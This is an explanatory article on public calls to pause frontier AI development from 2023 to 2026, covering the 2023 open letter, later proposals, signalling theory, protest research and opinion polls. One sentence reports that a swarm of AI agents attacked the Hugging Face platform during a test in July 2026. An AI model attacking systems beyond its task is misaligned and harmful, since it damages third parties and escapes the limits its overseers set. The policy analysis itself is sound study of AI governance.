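# Calls to pause AI development: their effects on government policy and safety funding

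## What has been demanded, and what would count as an effect

A call for a pause in AI development is a public demand that companies or governments temporarily halt some work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a halt, whether voluntary or required by law, is called a moratorium. A handful of companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Advocates of a pause mostly argue that the models are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them, and that a halt would give safety research and law time to catch up. Opponents argue that it would delay large benefits and let China take the lead.

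Campaigners, academics, AI company staff and US senators have called for a pause in AI development since March 2023. These calls can have effects even if no moratorium follows. They may inform a government, change what it enacts, or move money into safety research.

### The letter of March 2023

The best-known call is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technologies. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest language model open to the public. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the computing-heavy process in which a model learns from data. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor.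 If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The laboratories were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with independent experts auditing them. Alongside this the signatories wanted developers and policymakers to speed up seven pieces of governance:

- new regulators for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
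- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

The funding request names no sum, no deadline and no particular government, so it is hard to say later whether anybody met it.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, narrowed the demand. The pause would not affect most AI research or any system already on the market. The institute had no exact definition of "more powerful than GPT-4" and suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. It also conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, and hoped that the letter and the pause would "help channel the political will" for them.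 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed the letter, described an even looser aim in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which was to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. Judging the letter only by whether laboratories stopped for six months would therefore miss much of what its backers wanted.

### Four demands that often share one name

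The 2023 letter is the standard example of a call for an immediate, temporary pause. More recently, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed one in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Hard negotiation over an international slowdown would follow. If the talks failed because China was set on racing, he would let development resume, as slowly as possible without losing the race.

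A conditional pause takes effect only if a stated condition is met. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have the United States pause only if China does too, and rates the chances as "very low". The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a similar condition from Anthropic, that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to agree. A politician can endorse a pause on these terms and change nothing for years, because meeting the condition depends on others.

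Some people ask only for the means to slow down later. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish between a "Halt" and an "Off Switch". A Halt is a global moratorium on frontier AI until researchers have justified confidence that it is safe to proceed, and an Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make a halt possible on demand. They favor both, but argue that the Off Switch should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need to use it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies by the site's later count, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

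The last demand is a superintelligence ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on building AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition has no end date and would not cover weaker systems. Signatories disagree about what to call it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is explicitly a ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders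 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes it as permanent, with a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

Amodei's essays fit none of these well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed speed limits in law. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, those limits include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. That is still a temporary halt to some advanced AI development.

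Headlines further blur the difference between calling for a pause and calling for the means to pause. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, wording that Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes in full. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, kept the distinction. The headline over Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described Anthropic as urging "a global pause on development". A month later, CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* presented the employees' request for tools as a call to slow down. The difference matters for measuring effects because a government that funded research on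 verifying a slowdown would go a long way toward meeting the employees' request, but would not address the central demand of the 2023 letter.

### Two other moratoria in the news

"AI moratorium" can also refer to a separate proposal to stop the construction of data centers, which house the chips that AI runs on. People support this for many reasons, including electricity bills, and a company can still train its models elsewhere if one county halts construction. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argued after the US elections of November 2026 that voters wanted a pause on AI itself, and that the way to get one was to target the chips. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan made both demands in one interview, asking for an immediate pause on advanced models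 and on data center construction.

The other proposed moratorium would have halted state regulation of AI and let development continue. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and in July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. A count of speeches or news stories that mention an "AI moratorium" therefore mixes together people who want opposite things.

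### The main calls, 2023 to 2026

- 22 March 2023: Future of Life Institute letter. Immediate pause of at least six months.
- May 2025: Barnett and Scher. Build the means to halt, then halt.
- 22 October 2025 (the date in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)): *Statement on Superintelligence*. Ban with two conditions for lifting it.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic. An option to pause, which rival laboratories would coordinate.
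- 28 July 2026 (the date of Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*): *Pacing the Frontier*. Tools for a later slowdown.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei's first essay. A slower pace.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders's bill. Permanent superintelligence ban.
- November 2026: a congresswoman, in Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Ban plus pause.
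- 30 November 2026: Amodei's second essay. Speed limits in law.
- 1 December 2026: Lifland. Immediate pause.
- 7 December 2026: Slotkin's interview. Immediate pause, data centers included.

The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement is left out because its signatories did not demand a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the single sentence, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It came two months after the pause letter, so it may have influenced what governments did from that summer on more than the letter did.

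### Outcomes, from weak to strong

Almost any call has some effect if a newspaper story counts as one. The outcomes below run from the cheapest to the most demanding.

1. Media attention. The Future of Life Institute could list coverage of its 2025 statement from the Associated Press to the Washington Post within days.
2. Public opinion, meaning a change in what people think after a call. On the day it launched that statement the institute also released a poll in which, Hardin writes, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The pollsters had asked before the launch, so the 64% cannot be an effect of it.
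3. Legislators' statements, such as Slotkin's interview. These are awkward to classify, since a senator's call for a pause may itself be an effect of earlier calls.
4. Bills. Sanders's is one. A legislator can introduce a bill with no prospect of passing it, and most bills die.
5. Government action: a law, an order, a budget line, a new body or a treaty commitment. Hearings and summits fall short of this. So does the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which, according to Ya Libnan, AI companies voluntarily agreed to police themselves.
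6. Money spent. Here that means safety funding, money for research meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, once somebody has actually paid it out.

These effects are ranked by strength and need not occur in that order. A philanthropist can read an open letter and fund a laboratory without any legislator's involvement, and a ministry can act even if public opinion hasn't changed.

### What would have happened anyway

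The effect of a call is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute listed developments since its letter, including a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law and hearings in the US Congress. On the same page Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained, "No new laws have passed." Neither remark measures the letter's effect, because the hearings might have taken place anyway and the letter could have moved a bill closer to passage even though no new laws had passed.

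ChatGPT is the most obvious rival cause. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and legislators could try it for themselves. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, so close to the letter that dates alone can hardly separate their effects. Policy work already under way is another possible cause. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, and the US standards agency NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The Future of Life Institute said in its answers to questions about the letter that it already supported both efforts.

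For the calls of 2026, the main rival explanations are jumps in AI capability and security incidents. Amodei gave those two reasons for his September essay: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He wrote that the 2023 proposal "made little sense back then". By his own account, events rather than the 2023 letter changed his mind, though he took his title from the employees' July statement and linked to it. People's stated reasons are seldom complete, however, and Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, noted that an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns days before.

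The effects of these rival causes are hard to separate from the effects of the calls because the same causes also produce the calls. A startling new model prompts researchers to write letters and officials to convene meetings, so letters and meetings will rise and fall together even if no official reads a letter. The model and the letter may also both have been needed, the model to create the worry and the letter to give officials something to answer. In that case, it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

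### Process tracing

Statistical methods are of little use here because there have been so few calls for a pause, and there is no comparable world without them. Researchers usually turn to process tracing instead. They take a single case, write down what evidence they would expect to find if each rival explanation were true, and look for it in drafts, emails, minutes and interviews.

In the letter's first week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to stop new GPT releases. The Future of Life Institute cited this complaint when describing the momentum its letter had added to. If the letter prompted the complaint, the group decided to file after its staff learned of the letter, and the complaint probably mentions it. If GPT-4 prompted both, emails from the days after its release on 14 March may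 already discuss a filing. Methodologists call the order of events a hoop test, because the claim that the letter prompted the complaint has to pass it, but passing proves little. An internal message proposing to file because the letter had just come out would be a smoking gun, which would strongly support the claim but whose absence would barely weaken it.

Marc Rotenberg, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is on the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories. Signatories heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign, so he may have known of it before the public did. The publication date is therefore the wrong point from which to measure how quickly the complaint followed. His signature also suggests a third explanation, that his alarm about GPT-4 led to both the signature and the complaint.

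## What a demand for a pause tells a government

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission who saw Rotenberg's name under the 2023 letter learned that he was alarmed about AI, but she may not have learned anything about GPT-4. If he would have signed such a letter about any powerful new model, his signature was not evidence about GPT-4 in particular.

A call for a pause can give a government evidence that AI is more dangerous than officials had assumed. It can also be evidence that enough voters care about the issue to make inaction politically risky. Scientists' letters are mostly evidence about AI, while street protests are mostly evidence about voters. The relevant theories come largely from work on diplomacy, petitions and marches, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

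### Costly signals

Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, including people who don't believe it but would gain if a government did. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an article on credibility in politics, starts from the problem that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know when others can see that they have reasons to misrepresent it.

A costly signal gets around the problem, because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in a brief of October 2023. Its researchers define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. They list four mechanisms:

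- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs: paying from the start, for instance by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs: taking on a cost that falls due later, such as continuing checks on how data centers use their chips.
- Reducible costs: paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that people can interpret.

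CSET wrote about governments and companies, but the mechanisms it describes also apply fairly well to individuals. An employee who resigns and gives up shares has incurred a sunk cost. A chief executive who promises to stop training at some level of danger ties his hands, provided that somebody would notice and mind if he continued. Signing an open letter takes a minute and may lose the signer some standing among colleagues. Someone who offers to pause if China does too gives up almost nothing until China agrees.

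### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is serious. She then hears that a respected researcher has signed a call for a pause, and she thinks the researcher was 1.5 times as likely to sign if the danger is serious as if it is not. Her 10% chance equals odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, she multiplies those odds by 1.5, which gives 1.5 to 9, or a chance of about 14%.

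Suppose instead that an engineer at an AI company resigns over safety and forfeits valuable equity. The legislator thinks this is ten times as likely if the danger is serious as if it is not. The odds that the danger is serious become 10 to 9, and her estimate rises to about 53%.

Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio. The sacrifice behind a demand matters only if it changes this ratio. A hunger strike is an extreme sacrifice, but someone who has been certain of catastrophe for twenty years would probably have gone on one whatever the latest models could do. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the legislator's estimate should stay near 10%.

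Mixed motives lower the ratio. Suppose an engineer in this position has a 10% chance of resigning over safety if the danger is serious and a 1% chance if it is not. Suppose there is also a 5% chance, in both cases, that the engineer leaves for some other reason but mentions safety when leaving. The totals are then 15% and 6%, so the ratio drops from 10 to 2.5 and the legislator's estimate is about 22% instead of 53%. Her estimate falls because she cannot tell the two kinds of resignation apart, even if she doesn't suspect this particular engineer of lying.

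A government has many reasons to be suspicious of calls for a pause. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the 2023 letter, had incorporated his own company, xAI, that same month to compete with OpenAI. Campaign groups and authors gain publicity from alarm. An established AI company can afford compliance costs that would put a newcomer out of business, so it might ask for strict rules even if it thought the danger imaginary. This makes the speed limits proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hard to judge. They would bind Anthropic, which makes his proposal look sincere, but a company near the front loses less than the companies behind it from a rule that slows everyone down.

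The legislator should also count the people who did not resign as evidence. If she knows that ten engineers had the same information and the same equity at stake, and only one left, her estimate is about 32%, using the original 10% and 1%.

Ten signatures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise her estimate from 10% to about 86% only if the signatories had made up their minds independently. In 2023 they had mostly seen the same product launches, and the Future of Life Institute had itself invited the early signatories. If all ten signed for the same reason, her estimate should stay close to the 14% she reached after a single signature.

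### What officials can learn from a crowd

In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann models how a leader should interpret a protest. Each citizen in the model knows something about whether the government's policy is a mistake, and protesting takes time and effort. The leader can see how many people protest but not what they know.

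Some protesters are extremists who want to push the leader to change policy, and they protest whatever they have learned. Extremists who prefer the current policy stay at home whatever they have learned, and moderates who barely care which policy wins stay at home too. Only activist moderates, who care enough to act but would not protest without a reason, decide based on what they have learned. The leader therefore subtracts the number of extremists she expected from the turnout and changes policy if the estimated number of activist moderates passes a threshold. If 1,000 people march and she expected 900 of them regardless, she learns only from the other 100.

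On this model, a tenth letter from a group that has wanted a halt since 2023 should have very little influence on a government, while a demand from someone who used to oppose a pause should have more. Amodei's change of mind is the kind of event that should have more influence, whatever one thinks of his commercial motives.

*Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) showed that if each citizen's own information is too imprecise, a policymaker can learn nothing from a petition no matter how many people sign, even if she and the citizens want nearly the same thing. People with weak evidence and a slight preference for action would sign whatever their evidence showed, so a policymaker who realizes this ignores the signatures. In the worked example, the ratio of 1.5 would fall to 1, and multiplying 1 by itself ten or ten thousand times still gives 1. Battaglini also found that social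 media may make petitions informative in some conditions. A later paper by Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, concluded from a model that people can also inform the policymaker by pooling their information in large enough groups before they act.

Most members of the public who signed the 2023 letter had little private information about frontier AI, while researchers inside the laboratories had a lot. Battaglini's result suggests that a legislator could learn more about the danger from a short list of insiders than from tens of thousands of other names, although she may still learn something about voters from the long list.

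An uninformative message can still matter. Rasmusen (1993) considered political action that conveys only that the sender strongly wants the politician to change her mind. She learns nothing from it directly, but it may prompt her to look into the question herself, and the sender hopes she will then agree. An open letter could work this way on a minister who distrusts every signatory. Observers would see an inquiry or a new expert body, but no sign that anyone had accepted the letter's argument.

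Protests can also change opinions as well as reveal them. *Do political protests matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. It used rain as a natural experiment, since rain kept people away from some rallies for reasons unrelated to local politics. Members of Congress whose districts had large protests then voted more conservatively, and each additional protester added more than one Republican vote at the next election. The researchers concluded that the rallies had changed people's views as well as displaying them. This is better causal evidence than most studies of protest offer, but the Tea Party could work through one of two large parties, and campaigners for an AI pause cannot yet rely on doing the same.

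### What the signatories meant

These models assume that a signature means roughly what the letter says. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), checked this for the 2023 letter in *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones with links to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Those too busy for a 30-minute interview could fill in a form.

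Almost none of the signatories the students spoke to had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and none was strongly confident that one was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected a pause. Several disagreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

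The signatories wanted the letter to get somebody's attention. Some were thinking of the companies. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone falls behind. Others, including the roboticist Alan Winfield, were thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models more reliable, would have been content if the moratorium failed but the public noticed the risks.

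The signatories' worries varied just as much. A large majority talked about misinformation, job losses, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, and the power a few companies were accumulating, and did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. A smaller number feared extinction, including the programmer James Koppel, who thought nobody should build anything stronger than GPT-4. But every signatory the students heard from thought AI was developing too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market.

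In terms of the worked example, a signature has a different likelihood ratio for each claim it might support. The early signatures were strong evidence that experts wanted regulation and were uneasy about the pace of AI development, weak evidence that they favored a six-month halt, and weaker evidence still that they expected human extinction. An official who read only the letter could easily have assumed the reverse.

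The study is small, and the 37 people who contributed may differ from the roughly three-quarters who did not. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May 2023, when it was already obvious that no laboratory would stop. People who had hoped for a pause may by then have preferred to say they had never expected one. The interviewees also read and approved how the students presented them, which would have let them revise an embarrassing answer.

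Hindsight may also have shaped the account of Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the effort as president of the Future of Life Institute. Six months after the letter, Tegmark said in an interview that he had never expected an immediate pause (Albergotti 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He said that many people were anxious but kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites, and that his main goal was "to make people feel safe having the conversation". In its answers to questions from the week after the letter's publication, the institute was already hoping to build political will for slower measures, which makes his account a bit more credible.

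If Tegmark's account is right, the letter's most important readers were other experts. A well-known professor's signature would have made it less embarrassing for the next professor to speak up, and the government would have learned mainly from what people said afterwards. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* describes a similar process in the East German city of Leipzig. It treats 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as a cascade that brought hidden information about the regime into the open. If the letter worked this way, its effect would also be very hard to measure, because the people it emboldened might never mention it.

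### Advertising and distraction

Many AI researchers disliked the letter, and some thought it would do harm. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, titled their response *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors complained of fearmongering and hype in the letter, which had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models.

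Their criticism contains two claims about what officials learn. The first is that a warning about uncontrollable "digital minds" advertises the technology by making it seem powerful. A minister who hears the warning could become more eager to have such companies in her country. The second is that attention to a future catastrophe takes attention away from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems or the treatment of the low-paid workers who label training data.

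Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that signatories meant to do neither. Most had no frontier model to sell, and many had signed because of present harms. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, and Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" and leave doomsday aside. The letter's list of policies also included watermarking and liability, which can help with harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

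That answers a charge about motives, but the critics' main point is about effects. The text opened with a race to build minds no one could control, and an official who had never met Winfield would not have learned from it that he was concerned about moderators. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether such warnings reduce concern about present harms.

### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

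The usual starting point for what officials learn about voters is the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Social movements, 1768–2004* (2004) that movements try to show four qualities in public: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means looking like respectable people with a fair complaint, and unity means making the same demand. Numbers can be marchers or signatures. People show commitment by enduring something unpleasant, such as bad weather or arrest. Petitions and public statements belong to the same repertoire as marches, according to a definition by Tilly and Sidney Tarrow reproduced in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners.

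The 2023 letter did well on numbers, and on worthiness because of the professors who signed it. The interviews show that the signatories were less united than they appeared, but officials could not see that. The letter did badly on commitment because signing it was so easy.

Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested Tilly's framework by showing 269 Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, edited to vary the four qualities. The demonstration had about 500 people in some versions and more than 5,000 in others, according to Pacific Standard's *Political Protests Can Indeed Work*. Some versions showed banners with a single message and others a mix of grievances, and some showed parents walking with children and others broken windows and scuffles with police. Numbers and unity changed the politicians' opinions most. The experiment measured opinions right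 after a news clip, so it shows that politicians notice these qualities but not that they go on to vote differently.

PauseAI, an international network of volunteer groups that campaigns for a global pause, has built its strategy on this framework. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes begin with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who is more or less persuaded by a policy expert's briefing. She does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with a growing industry and no constituent has ever written to her about the issue. After six months of letters from voters, she can act on the same briefing. On this view, campaigners should keep supplying governments with arguments and proposals, but these will not be enough without a visible constituency of organized voters who will remember the issue at an election.

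Da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, say they have encountered this situation. They report that the Green MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position at their Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. This is a single conversation, reported in a fundraising post. By the theory's own standard, her reply is also a signal that is easy to send, since asking campaigners for more public support is a polite way to turn them down.

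They also argue that a politician who turns out to be wrong takes all the blame for an unusual position held alone, but shares it if many others held the same position. A visible movement therefore makes speaking less risky, even for legislators who already agree with it. Tegmark had a similar aim for the letter, though he wanted to make it safer for experts to speak.

It is unclear how large a constituency has to be, and PauseAI's is still small. PauseAI had spent about $600,000 since 2023 and had groups in more than 15 countries. The London protest it called the largest AI safety protest to date drew 300 people, fewer than the roughly 500 in the demonstration that Wouters and Walgrave classed as small.

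### Agendas and policy windows

Governments can attend to only a few problems at once. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) note that comparative studies find an agenda-setting effect, in which political elites pay more attention to an issue when people protest more about it. Studies of whether protest changes policy have mixed results, partly because most follow a single movement in a single country, which makes it hard to tell when protest works.

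The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why attention so often fails to produce policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people in US health and transport policy, he described three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis. In the second, specialists work out proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, changes of administration and the national mood. When the streams come together, a policy window opens and a government can act. Windows usually close quickly, so people who want a particular policy have to keep it ready and attach it to whatever problem comes along.

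ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have pushed AI into the problem stream in 2023 even without the letter. On Kingdon's account, the letter would have defined the problem as one of speed and control, and offered a solution. The pause was a half-finished solution, with no exact threshold and no draft law, whereas the European Union was already preparing an AI law. Kingdon's theory suggests that a government wanting to respond to the alarm would choose a policy already in preparation, and that a call for a pause may speed up policies its signatories hardly mentioned.

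Da Rui and Fournes conclude that a movement must exist before an accident creates an opportunity to act, because nobody can organize one in the few weeks that follow. They also accept that a pause needs technical plans for verification and enforcement, which they leave mostly to other organizations.

### Is a pause a good thing to demand?

A government may learn from a demand for a pause that people are worried about AI, yet still dislike the idea of a pause. Campaigners hope that it will then adopt a milder policy. Sociologists call the wider phenomenon the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more radical members change support for its moderates. Support can rise because a demand to halt AI makes a demand to audit it look reasonable, or fall because officials come to associate people who want audits with those who want a halt. Experiments on other movements, and recently on AI, have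 looked for both effects.

Some signalling theory is discouraging for campaigners. In a model by Gavious and Mizrahi, politicians reject clear radical demands but grant moderate changes to moderate campaigners. Radical change happens when politicians misread what campaigners want and start negotiating. Gavious and Mizrahi illustrate this with the Leipzig demonstrations, which Lohmann saw as successfully conveying information. One model explains the revolution by clear communication and the other by misunderstanding, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either.

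The policy analyst Anton Leicht applied the question to AI in *Press Play To Continue* in March 2026, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction. He treats such a halt as one version of a pause. Leicht thinks a pause is bad policy, but he addresses much of his case to readers who disagree. He argues that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should not campaign for a pause.

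Part of his argument is that support for the moratorium came from the left of the Democratic Party and the populist right, and bills backed by that pairing, such as caps on credit card interest, rarely get 60 votes in the Senate. Moderates may even gain from condemning the proposal, because a senator who wants to regulate AI without looking hostile to technology can easily show this by attacking the moratorium. The proposal then leads moderates to signal opposition to a pause, the opposite of what campaigners intended.

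Leicht also doubts that the radical flank effect can help, because it requires moderates who share the radicals' broad goal, and he saw none. Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the Sanders data center bill within hours, using words like "idiocy" and "China First", and he mentioned Elissa Slotkin as a moderate whose own AI proposal had nothing in common with it. Slotkin herself called for a pause in December 2026, data centers included, so that example no longer holds. Her call shows that Leicht was too confident that moderates would reject the radicals' goal, though it does not prove that the Sanders bill moved her, since elections and several security incidents came in between.

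He worries most about what would happen if the campaign for a pause succeeded. People who fear job losses, higher electricity bills or concentrated wealth outnumber those who fear losing control of AI. If these groups together pass a moratorium before an election, they will probably pass the easy domestic part and leave the international treaty for later. Development would then move to countries where voters in democracies have no say. Da Rui and Fournes agree that a unilateral pause is not a long-term answer, and they call for a binding treaty. To guard against drift, they rely on a charter for local groups and the power to withdraw PauseAI's name from any that stray. Those rules give them some control over their own members, but they can't control what senators write into a bill.

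Some people who share the campaigners' fears would prefer a softer demand, such as a rule that companies must prove a model safe before releasing it. English opponents of housebuilding have done well by campaigning for the countryside and for conditions on planning permission instead of a halt to building. Tegmark told Albergotti that he wanted something similar for AI, a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, and expected its safety standards to cause a pause on some work. Da Rui and Fournes answer that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. The Belgian experiment gives them some support, since unity was one of the two qualities that moved politicians most. But the experiment tested whether demonstrators agreed with one another, and a crowd could unite just as well behind a demand for safety tests.

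### What the theories predict

Several of these ideas conflict, and the historical record and experiments can help to choose between them.

- If officials respond to costly signals, they should cite resignations and warnings from insiders more than the number of signatures. Finding mostly head counts in speeches and memos would suggest that they treat letters as evidence about voters.
- Repeated calls from the same people should have less and less effect, and a call from a new kind of person should have more. This follows from Lohmann's model. The letter of 2023 and the calls of 2026 allow a rough comparison, with the large complication that AI itself had changed.
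- Calls should increase salience, the prominence of the issue in people's minds, more reliably than they change law. Where they do lead to government action, Rasmusen's argument points to inquiries, expert bodies and research money, because looking into a danger is much cheaper than halting an industry.
- Kingdon's theory implies that governments will mostly enact what specialists had already drafted. A law that copied a new idea from a pause letter within a few months would count against it.
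- PauseAI's argument requires more than favorable polls. Legislators who hear regularly from organized constituents should act more often than colleagues with the same private views who don't. Widespread but unorganized support for a pause should produce little.
- A positive radical flank effect should show up as more support for audits, licensing or other mild rules after people encounter a demand for a pause. Leicht's account predicts that moderates will denounce the pause and that milder proposals will gain nothing or lose ground.
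- If the critics are right about distraction, concern about present harms should fall when people read warnings of catastrophe, and money and legislative time should move away from those harms. If they are right about advertising, officials who take the warnings seriously should become more eager to attract AI companies.

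## Opinion polls on pausing AI

Most Americans tell pollsters they would support a pause on AI development, but most prefer mandatory safety rules to a pause when given the choice. Hardly any name AI as the issue that decided their vote. PauseAI's strategists describe roughly this situation when they argue that favorable polls achieve little without organized voters.

### Asking about a pause directly

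On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Of those polled, 69% said they would support it (41% strongly), 13% were opposed and 18% were unsure.

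The question included the signatories' reason for a pause but no reason against one. YouGov soon ran a second poll that split people into three groups. Support was 58% among those who heard nothing about the letter, 60% among those who heard both sides, and 61% among those who heard only the case for a pause.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked its own balanced version of the question later that month, telling people that some technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. The group thought its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure, but that is probably only part of the reason. Hearing both sides made almost no difference in YouGov's second poll. Support under the one-sided wording also fell eight points between YouGov's first and second polls, more than the gap between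 any two wordings in the second. The mix of respondents can evidently matter as much as the wording. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, and its respondents may have been less keen on a pause to begin with.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) repeated YouGov's original question in the AIMS survey, a recurring study of what Americans think about AI, and again found 69% support for a pause. It also added a companion question that presented the pause from its critics' point of view, and 66% still supported it.

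Two polls from 2025 had similar results with different wording. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked about a pause lasting until stronger regulations were in place. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has a stake in the answer, asked about an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, gives the exact figure as 64%.

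| Dates | Pollster | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause, signatories' case given | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Pause, both sides given | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| May–July 2023 | Anthis and colleagues | 1,099 adults | Six-month pause, signatories' case given | 69% support |
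| May–July 2023 | Anthis and colleagues | 1,099 adults | Six-month pause, critics' case given | 66% support |
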